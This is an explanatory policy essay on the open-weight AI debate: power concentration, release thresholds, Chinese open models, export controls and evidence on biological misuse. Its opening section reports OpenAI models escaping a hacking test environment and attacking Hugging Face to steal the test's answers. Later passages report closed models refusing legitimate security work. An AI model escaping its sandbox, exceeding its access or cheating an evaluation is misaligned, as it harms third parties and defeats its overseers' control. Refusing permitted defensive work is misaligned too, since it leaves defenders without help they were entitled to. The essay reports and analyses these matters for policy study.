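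Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters off. They broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

Supporters of open weights quickly used the story. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported the remark and noted that his business depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, concluded that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. His argument supports looser safeguards on closed models, and it would hold even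 if nobody published any weights.

Supporters of control drew the opposite lesson from the incident. Congressman Ted Lieu cited it when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. Zvi points out that the bill would not cover open-weight models, which nobody can shut down.

Some retellings of the attack are wrong or overstated. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrongly identifies Claude as the attacker. Mint's headline, *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, credits GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the model helped contain the attack quickly, but the company's disclosure says the model was used to analyse the log.

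The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defenders in an emergency. SC Media also quotes a security practitioner who still uses an older Claude model because the newer ones block legitimate analysis. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its team's requests for security work.

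Two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, partly address this problem through programmes that give approved defenders access to their most capable models for security work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. Approval in advance would probably have prevented many of the refusals, but using a hosted model would still have sent the stolen credentials outside the company. Small firms that have never heard of the programmes also can't benefit from them. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model that can run locally "vetted and ready before an incident", but adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

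The incident also does not settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. No open-weight model took part in the attack, so it is not evidence of how much damage criminals could do with one. A model that will examine malicious code for an investigator may well do the same for a criminal. The incident does support the letter's claim that closed models can be dangerous too, although in this case the developer had turned off the safeguards itself.

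It also seems to count against the letter's claim that defenders need comparable capabilities. Forlini reports that GLM-5.2 was considered as capable as GPT-5.5, which is an earlier model than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two attackers, and the other attacker was stronger still. For reading logs, at least, the defenders managed with a model that was probably weaker than either attacker. A rule restricting the release of only those models more capable than GLM-5.2 would still have left them with the model they used.

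### Who decides what AI may be used for?

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. She also wants AI treated as a public good. The argument about power would hold even if closed models were cheap, reliable and well protected against misuse, because a few companies would still decide which questions the models answered, what research they assisted and who could use them. Those decisions matter more as people rely more on AI to work, learn and argue.

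Current technology tends to concentrate power. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that developers make models more intelligent by using more computing power, data and energy, so AI is moving into ever larger data centres that few can afford. Its author cites Amodei's description of advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", asks who would rule that country, and worries that power could become concentrated by default, without anyone planning it.

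In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander writes that open-weight models are the only kind users can truly own, whereas companies "temporarily let you use" closed models under their own rules. Even a company that grants generous access can restrict or withdraw it whenever it likes. He thinks that if AI becomes central to the economy, this difference could determine whether people live as free yeomen, the small farmers who owned their land, or as "corporate serfs".

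Anthropic did something like this in June 2026. It limited the help that Fable 5 gave to people developing frontier language models, some of them potential competitors, without making the limits visible to users. After complaints, it apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. Writing about one of Anthropic's reversals in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) says the problem was that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that it had decided badly. This objection would also apply to a better-behaved company, because the company would still be the one deciding.

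Governments can also take advantage of the same concentration of control. In June 2026, export controls cut off every user of Fable 5 through an order to a single company. That would be impossible with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The Cato Institute values open models partly as protection against officials who interfere with access to information.

The argument applies to countries as well as individuals. The Tony Blair Institute advises countries such as Britain and Japan to build on open models instead of trying to match American and Chinese developers. In the foreword to its paper, Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, says his government chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Ukraine can adapt its copy however it likes, and nobody can take it away.

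Anyone who uses an open-weight model from Google still depends on Google for the next one. Alexander notes that people with an open-weight model can use it but lack the computing power to improve on it as a frontier laboratory could. If developers stop publishing weights, as Alibaba did with its latest Qwen model, everyone else is left with a copy that slowly falls behind. Open weights therefore weaken companies that develop models much more than companies that own chips and data centres. Even so, having a fallback only a few months behind the best closed models seriously limits what the developers of those models can demand.

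The harder objection is that people who want to make weapons would not need permission either. Seger was the lead author of a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, quoted by Georgetown University's CSET, which argued that the risks of opening some highly capable future models might outweigh the benefits. The two views are compatible, because every restriction concentrates power but a large enough danger can still justify one. Alexander believes that people could stay free without open weights, but that the ways to do so are "fewer and harder". For example, a law might forbid AI companies to cut off lawful customers without notice, but unlike open weights, it would protect people only as long as the government was willing to enforce it.

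### When would blocking a release be justified?

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, places himself "firmly in the open-weights camp" but accepts that a government might one day have to stop a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, he says that it should first have clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
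2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of shifting access to another country or another way of distributing the model?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems, which excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this level, though he thinks one eventually will. The test applies to closed models too.

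For everything less serious, Buytaert would regulate AI roughly as governments regulate driving. Car manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and a bar can lose its liquor licence. He would make model developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Sites that distribute models would check where files came from and that nobody had tampered with them. Companies that build products would limit what a model can access and do without human approval, and users would be held responsible for deliberate misuse.

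This division of responsibility suits a bank or a software company, but it offers little protection against a person who downloads a model to plan an attack. That person chooses the tools, the permissions and the purpose, and there is no product builder to stop them. Buytaert recognises that the release of a very dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. In the worst cases, then, safety would depend almost entirely on his two questions.

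They are good questions, and they address what Amodei left open: what should follow a failed test. The difficulty is that Buytaert's rule requires clear evidence, and tests will often be inconclusive, as Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 was. The developer could then publish. Özcan and colleagues would make it wait, because they put the burden of proof on the developer. Much of the disagreement between moderate people on the two sides is about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty.

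AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* agrees with Buytaert. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if weighing "proven risks" against the benefits showed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. The word "proven" makes this test hard to meet, since people most want to prevent the worst risks before they are proven.

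Brookings and the Cato Institute object more generally to rules that single out openness. Brookings argues that such rules would favour domestic developers of closed models and let other countries lead in open models. It adds that a few dominant companies could then capture their regulators and obtain policies that keep out new competitors. Cato argues that open and closed models suit different users, and that the government should not choose between them. Both deny that open models are inherently more dangerous than closed ones.

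This is a strong case against banning all open-weight models, because most of them are harmless. It is weaker against a threshold, whose supporters claim only that an open-weight model is harder to control than an equally capable closed one. Brookings itself calls the lack of guardrails "a fair critique".

A rule that does not mention openness can still affect open and closed models very differently. Frank warns that a licensing regime would in effect close all models. The AI Kill Switch Act errs in the other direction, since it would impose a duty on large closed developers and leave equally capable open models alone. Zvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. Buytaert accepts that a choice is necessary and proposes a test for where to draw the line. Brookings and Cato do not say what evidence would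 persuade them to withhold a model.

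## Can limits work when the leading open models come from China?

Buytaert's second question is whether blocking a release would reduce the danger or merely shift access to another country. It became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched top American models in several areas. An American law can stop an American company from publishing weights, but it cannot stop Moonshot, and people anywhere can download what Moonshot publishes. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, citing GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

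### The ban that American officials considered

American officials had discussed restricting Chinese models well before Kimi K3. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which relies on reporting by Axios, describes several plans from 2025. The Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and circulated draft rules that would have used supply-chain security powers against Chinese open models. The White House discussed letting American companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures. Officials who feared that regulation would slow American AI got the proposals dropped, but some of those officials had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared.

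In July 2026 the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated the question again with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a *New York Times* report. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, also based on the newspaper's reporting, says the White House at one point preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. After technology companies objected, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Most of this comes from unnamed officials, so it is good evidence of what they discussed but weaker evidence of how close any ban came to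 adoption.

On 4 August the White House told American AI companies that it would not test Chinese open-weight models under its new safety framework, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times. The report also relies on unnamed sources, and the government had not published the framework. The exemption was a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory testing of both open and closed models. But its effect was limited because the programme was voluntary and Moonshot could have declined to take part anyway.

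By mid-November the US government had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their open models. Officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the measure had much support.

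This kind of pressure could discourage the use of Chinese models even without a formal ban. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* also quotes his warning that frightening the big cloud companies would push start-ups to "sketchier providers".

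Putting a company on the Entity List might achieve less than supporters hope. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, yet Hugging Face could still download its GLM-5.2 model and use it to investigate the July attack. The list mainly controls what American companies supply to a foreign firm, and downloading a public file supplies the firm with nothing.

### What the futility argument rules out

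Opponents often argue that national limits are futile. They say such limits deprive law-abiding domestic firms of a useful tool, while criminals can still get the files elsewhere. The strength of this argument depends on what the limit forbids and what it is meant to achieve.

This argument is strongest against a ban on using Chinese models, if the purpose is to prevent attacks. Amodei himself has pointed out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, which are the most likely to obey such a ban. Many attackers are also outside American jurisdiction. A joint report by the House select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban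 on use would not have affected that attacker, but it could have prevented Hugging Face's investigators from using GLM-5.2.

The two committees also worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models and build hidden flaws into their products. The objection that limits are futile is weak against a ban meant to prevent this, because the ban would bind the same companies the committees want to protect. But it would be hard to enforce, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product without revealing where it came from. Anysphere, for example, built the Composer 2 model in its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi. A ban on use would therefore need something like the disclosure rule that officials discussed in November.

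The effect of a ban on release depends on its capability threshold. If the United States forbade its own companies to publish models as capable as Kimi K3, attackers could download Kimi K3 instead, so the ban would achieve almost nothing. A threshold above every Chinese open model would deny attackers capabilities they could not yet get elsewhere. But American companies already keep their most capable models closed, so at present such a ban would mostly forbid releases that no company is planning.

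The benefit of a higher threshold would also be temporary, lasting long enough to fix a lot of software but not to develop a vaccine. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee reports a similar gap. In September an American developer found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

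The argument that limits are futile is least convincing against testing. Tests provide information, and officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without its developer's permission. American and British government testers assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in July, before the White House announced its exemption. Their results can help banks and hospitals judge how quickly they need to prepare. But testers cannot examine a Chinese model before publication without the developer's help, or stop its release if it fails. An American rule that blocked the release of models that failed testing would therefore face the same objection as a ban on release.

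### A model of who has to wait

The futility argument concentrates on attackers, who will supposedly get the capability anyway. Defenders may have to wait longer. In a mathematical model of this problem, Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model or use a foreign release.
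- Opportunistic attackers have few ways of getting a powerful model unless someone publishes it.
- Defenders include the many small organisations and independent programmers who maintain software. They often lack the adversaries' alternatives.

When a developer withholds a model, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders each wait a random length of time for an adequate substitute. The main variable is λ (lambda), the rate per year at which a group finds one. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a group with a rate of 2 waits six months on average.

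Commey's main condition is that the adversaries' rate is higher than the defenders'. If and only if this holds, withholding delays defenders more than adversaries and gives adversaries more expected time with the capability than defenders, even after the model discounts later years.

To calculate what a release would add, Commey multiplies the model's usefulness to a group, q, by the chance that the group would still have no substitute after t years:

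added capability = q × e^(−λt)

The table works through one of his cases over a single year. The adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as the defenders.

| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait | Chance of no substitute after a year | Added capability if the model is equally useful to both (q = 1) | Added capability if it is five times as useful to adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 2 | 6 months | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.677 |
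| Defenders | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

If the model is equally useful to both groups, release helps defenders more than four times as much as it helps adversaries, because most of the adversaries would have had a substitute by then. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release helps adversaries slightly more, even though they find substitutes faster. This could be true of a model that is much better at designing viruses than at stopping them.

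Opportunistic attackers, who are not in the table, have a rate close to zero, so a release gives them almost the full capability. Commey also counts the ordinary benefits of release and the irreversible losses. His main condition therefore shows whom withholding delays, but not whether withholding is wrong.

He then compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards is best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access before public release in 31.3%, keeping the model under controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right, and they change with the range of assumptions. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases when he narrows the range and in 32.3% when he widens it. Commey's model is more useful for identifying what a government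 should measure than for choosing a policy.

It also shows that a head start can do little for defenders. If defenders take two years on average to start using a model and adversaries find a substitute in three months, a year of early access protects a typical defender only about 11% of the time.

Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equally capable model. Withholding a model then deprives defenders of a tool without reducing the state's abilities, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm to outweigh that loss. This argument fits a secret Chinese model better than Kimi K3, because Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas a public release gives both the same one on the same day. Kimi K3 therefore makes an American ban on release look futile, but not especially harmful to defenders.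 A ban on use would be worse for them, because they would obey it while criminals kept using the model.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to unofficial tools, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western regulation, where officials see less of what they do. It cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

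Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions make matters worse overall. The smugglers may have moved only a small part of what China would have bought freely, and an employee who secretly uses a chatbot is not much like a terrorist looking for a model. The paper instead proposes building checks into the chips that run AI, supported by an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. This could preserve open weights while limiting what people do with them. But older chips would lack the checks, and a country that stayed outside the agreement could make chips without them, so the futility argument would apply to this proposal too.

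### Is Chinese progress the result of distillation?

The futility argument is much weaker if Chinese developers depend on American models for their progress. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July he said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs.

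Closed developers make similar complaints. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported in October that distillers had targeted Claude on an industrial scale. The company's response included preventing users from altering the conversation history, because they could extract the model's reasoning by doing so.

Company records could support or refute the accusation that false accounts were used. It is harder to establish how much of a model's ability came from copying. Fable 5 had been available for only a few weeks when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which left little time for copying from Fable to produce most of Kimi K3's abilities. However, a developer can train on a rival's answers late in training and may have copied earlier models too.

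Even if the accusation is true, it does not justify a rule against all open-weight models. Opponents object that such a rule would also restrict models whose developers had copied nothing. It would not cover a company that distilled a rival's model and kept the result private. A penalty for obtaining outputs by fraud would address the alleged wrong directly, whether or not the offender published weights. OpenAI, one of the companies with the most to lose from distillation, told the *New York Times* that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not a case against openness.

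Penalties would not recall a model that was already public, but they might slow the next one. Better protection against distillation would lengthen the period in which limits on American releases could be useful if Chinese laboratories rely heavily on the outputs of American models, but it would gain little time if they could have made most of their progress without them. The House committees believe that much of China's apparent progress comes from extracted capabilities. They also say American firms are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models, a practice that blocking fraudulent accounts would not stop.

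### Beijing's proposed export controls

The futility argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop them whenever it wanted, and so must have considered the risks of Kimi K3 and earlier releases acceptable. He wrote that openness had brought Chinese technology into use around the world and put pressure on expensive American competitors. He doubted that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because it already watches the domestic internet closely, but he thought that cyber threats to Chinese interests might.

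On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models above the thresholds described earlier. A commerce ministry spokesperson said non-state attackers could misuse the technology against critical infrastructure and government systems. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models with at least two trillion parameters, which is one of the proposed thresholds. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, so the threshold would cover more of the leading models as they grow.

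The consultation lasted until 15 November, but the announcement immediately required companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export catalogue and interprets it as a way for the government to collect data before deciding what to license.

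The proposal would not ban open release. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls, so people could keep using Kimi K3. The ministry also promised automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says these exports could proceed once registered. If the ministry keeps that promise, Chinese companies could go on publishing much as before. But the government would know more about what they were exporting and could later make the licences harder to get.

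It is therefore no longer safe to assume that Chinese releases will continue whatever the United States does. If Beijing held back China's most capable models, an American limit on equally capable models would be more effective, because attackers could not download a Chinese equivalent. Neither government can withdraw models that have already been released, so even joint restrictions would only affect capabilities beyond those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

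### Proposals for more American open models

Some American proposals try to replace Chinese models instead of banning them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify and address barriers to the use of American open models. It would also have the department publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering risks such as censorship, weak security and help with biological weapons, and comparing the models' cost and performance with those of American ones. In describing the bill, its sponsor mentions no limits on releasing or using models.

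The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026) and went to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. No later action has been reported. Its prospects are uncertain because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and the bill's sponsor is a Republican.

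The Manhattan Institute proposes giving closed developers an antitrust safe harbour in return for publishing weights. These companies want this legal protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation, without being accused of colluding. A company that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular and businesses cannot plan around them.

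This would give law-abiding companies an alternative to Chinese models without forbidding them anything. It would do little about attackers, who could still download whichever model suited them. The terms would also be hard to set. The institute wants models that are good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to their developers' intellectual property, and it admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. Kimi K3 makes that range narrower, because a model that can compete with it has to be close to the American frontier, where developers have the most to lose by publishing and the risk evaluation matters most. If a company's models kept failing that evaluation, Congress would have to decide whether the company could keep the antitrust protection without releasing anything.

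## What does the evidence on misuse show, and has it been cited fairly?

The usual standard for judging a model's danger before release is NTIA's marginal risk, which counts only the danger that the release adds. For example, a chatbot that explains how viruses reproduce is no more dangerous than a textbook that does the same. Buytaert's first question is a version of this standard. People who agree on it can still reach opposite conclusions because they compare the model with different things.

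### What marginal risk compares

| Compare people using the new open model with people using | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Web search, textbooks and videos | How much AI adds to older sources of information |
| Closed models with good safeguards | How much open release adds if closed developers protect their models well |
| Closed models that attackers have jailbroken | How much open release adds if they do not |
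| Open models that are already public | How much this one release adds |

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, for example, assumes well-protected closed models.

The best way to measure how much a model helps is to give people the same task and randomly assign them to use the model or to a control group that does without it. If six in ten students finish a task with a chatbot's help, we can't tell how much it helped unless we know how many would have finished with a search engine. Random assignment matters because keen or skilled students might otherwise choose the chatbot and make it look more useful than it is.

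The blogger 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, set two conditions for evidence that open models add to the danger of biological weapons. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that lack of information is what stops attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for instance, is probably getting enriched uranium, so governments control uranium instead of censoring physics textbooks.

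An example with invented numbers shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a person with web access has an 80% chance of learning what to do and then a 5% chance of getting the laboratory work right. The overall chance of success is 4%. Perfect information would raise it only to 5%, but a model that also coached the person at the bench and doubled the chance of getting the laboratory work right would raise it to 10%. Much of the argument about biology is therefore about whether a chatbot can teach practical skill as well as facts.

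The main objection to marginal risk, raised by Bengio and colleagues, is that small additions accumulate. If a regulator permitted any release that raised an attacker's chance of success by no more than 10% over the models already public, ten releases in a row could multiply that chance by about 2.6, because each model becomes part of the comparison for the next.

Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the web before chatbots, would show this growth, but it would be a poor guide to any single decision because blocking the eleventh model would not undo the release of the first ten. A regulator judging one release should compare the model with what attackers can already get, while a legislature writing a rule for all future releases should count the whole increase that the rule could prevent, minus the part that foreign developers' releases would cause anyway.

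The extra help a model gives criminals can also accumulate across tasks. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal hacking economy, but that AI agents running on criminals' own machines could help with many tasks at once. Researchers who test one task at a time would miss much of that effect. Saxe describes a possibility and does not measure it, but the point is useful for designing tests.

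### The 2023 audit of biology citations

The anonymous blogger 1a3orn stated these principles in order to check a policy paper against them. Elizabeth Seger led that 2023 paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI. She and her co-authors gave biological weapons as one of their reasons for keeping some models closed. 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in the paper and asked what each source showed. The blog post circulated among AI researchers on social media, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

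Some of the sources were only background. Two described AI systems that plan chemistry experiments. In one of these systems, GPT-4 used 17 specialised tools that human experts had built for it. 1a3orn thought that anyone able to assemble such a system probably did not need the model.

Other citations led to documents from AI companies. Seger and her co-authors cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds. 1a3orn found that OpenAI had described compounds that were "publicly available online", which suggests that the model added little. 1a3orn called Anthropic's material the best evidence of the set. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing Anthropic's models, and the company concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing fast.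 However, nobody outside Anthropic could see the data, and readers could not tell whether the experts had spent a similar amount of time searching the web.

That left two works that 1a3orn classed as attempts at science. One was an overview of ways chatbots might help an attacker. Its author called it an "open question" how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching dangerous topics.

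The other was an experiment, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of students without graduate training in science asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and received relevant answers. The experimenters had no group that used only the web, and they did not discuss how much the students could have found that way. Yet Seger and her co-authors cited the experiment twice, the Center for AI Safety cited it in an overview of catastrophic risks, and even the overview of chatbot risks drew on it.

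This is why 1a3orn wrote that the citations gave "an illusion of evidence". Readers who see a row of footnotes assume that several teams have reached the same result independently, but most of these footnotes cited opinion, data that nobody could inspect, or a single experiment without a control group. 1a3orn also complained that, apart from Anthropic's private tests, none of this work could have shown that open models were safe. For example, an experiment in which students use only chatbots cannot show that chatbots make no difference, even though it can show that they answer questions.

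1a3orn's audit has its own citation problem, because it described the policy paper by Seger and her co-authors as an argument for banning powerful open models. Commenters pointed out a footnote saying that the paper did not claim existing models were too risky. Seger and her co-authors wanted developers to assess each model and keep it closed if the risks outweighed the benefits. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between present and future models, but replied that the paper moved between claims about distant models and policies to begin soon.

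The audit also covers only one topic in one paper, so it cannot show that the whole case for limits lacked support. Its charge that Open Philanthropy had funded much of this research does not help establish whether the citations were sound. But its central finding has held up well. Several people who worried about biological risk, including some in the field, agreed that the published experiments did not show that 2023 models made attacks easier.

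### The Gopal study and its authors' reply

While 1a3orn was writing, Gopal and colleagues (2023) published a second experiment, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* It dealt directly with open weights. Participants with college- to graduate-level knowledge of biology had to find out how feasible it would be to obtain the 1918 influenza virus for use as a weapon. They had to pretend to have bad intentions and make those intentions obvious.

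Participants questioned two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. One was the ordinary model, and the other had been altered by the researchers to remove its refusals and trained further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for documents that the models mentioned. The participants found several of the necessary steps but not all. The researchers, who knew the field, had found a complete route in scientific publications and other online sources, and they marked the participants' work against it.

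Participants could use the web as well as the models, and again no group had only web search, so the experiment could not show which of the two had helped. Gopal and colleagues wrote that they did not claim the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that a chatbot makes it easier for a non-expert to understand a subject and judge whether an idea is feasible. 1a3orn answered that people could have said the same of Google when it was new, and that few would have banned search engines for that reason.

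After the criticism, the researchers revised the paper to say that the altered model had not really learned anything from the virology papers. 1a3orn objected that they reported no experiment that could establish this.

One of the study's authors then replied on the forum where the audit had appeared, without claiming to speak for the whole team. The author accepted that a web-search group, which the team had considered and decided against, would have made the study much more rigorous. They also accepted that the study did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but maintained that more capable future models would widen access to dangerous viruses. They argued that a language model is useful because it works as a cheap expert tutor, not because it repeats published facts. They asked sceptics whether they would also bet that such models would have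 almost no effect on drug development or biology research over the next three to ten years.

That is a strong question for anyone who thinks AI will transform medicine but never help an attacker. It doesn't settle how large the effect would be, or whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology thought the main barriers were practical. The author replied from experience that beginners in a lab mostly ask which protocol to use or how to check a result, and that a chatbot can answer such questions. A critic responded that closed chatbots answer them too, because nearly all such questions sound innocent. If so, help with ordinary lab work would not be a good reason to limit open models in particular, although help with openly malicious requests still could be.

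Another SecureBio employee defended the field differently, arguing that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, so outsiders see only part of the reason for their views. This is a real difficulty, but it also means outsiders cannot detect errors in the unpublished evidence. Independent specialists given access to that evidence could check it without making it public.

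The study tested Llama 2, which is far weaker than the open models of 2026, so it doesn't show what those models can do. Nor does 1a3orn's audit, which found that the evidence was poor in 2023.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers assigned 77 of them to use language models along with the web, and 76 to use the web without language models. The models were leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions, turned off. One of the trial's senior authors was Luca Righetti, whose own estimates of deaths from AI-assisted attacks are worrying.

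The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The tasks were a stand-in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence, and used a type of virus common in gene therapy. Before the results were in, the researchers registered their main measure of success as completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

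Four people with language models (5.2% of that group) and five with only the web (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the web-only rate, but with only nine successes in total, this estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

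Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success in a typical task by a factor of 1.42, though the interval is also wide, from 0.74 to 2.62. Under their model, the probability that the effect is positive is about 86%.

The participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In that task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the web group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Members of both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

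Hong and colleagues concluded from the trial that the models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but gave a modest benefit. It would be wrong for opponents of limits to cite the trial as proof that AI gives novices no help, or for supporters to quote the factor of 1.42 without its interval.

The trial also partly tests a forecast Amodei gave Congress in 2023. He said that, on a straightforward extrapolation, there was a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in every missing step of a biological attack within two to three years. About two years later, novices using the best models still failed at the laboratory work almost every time. However, the forecast had up to a year left, and a model might supply every step without enabling a beginner to carry them out.

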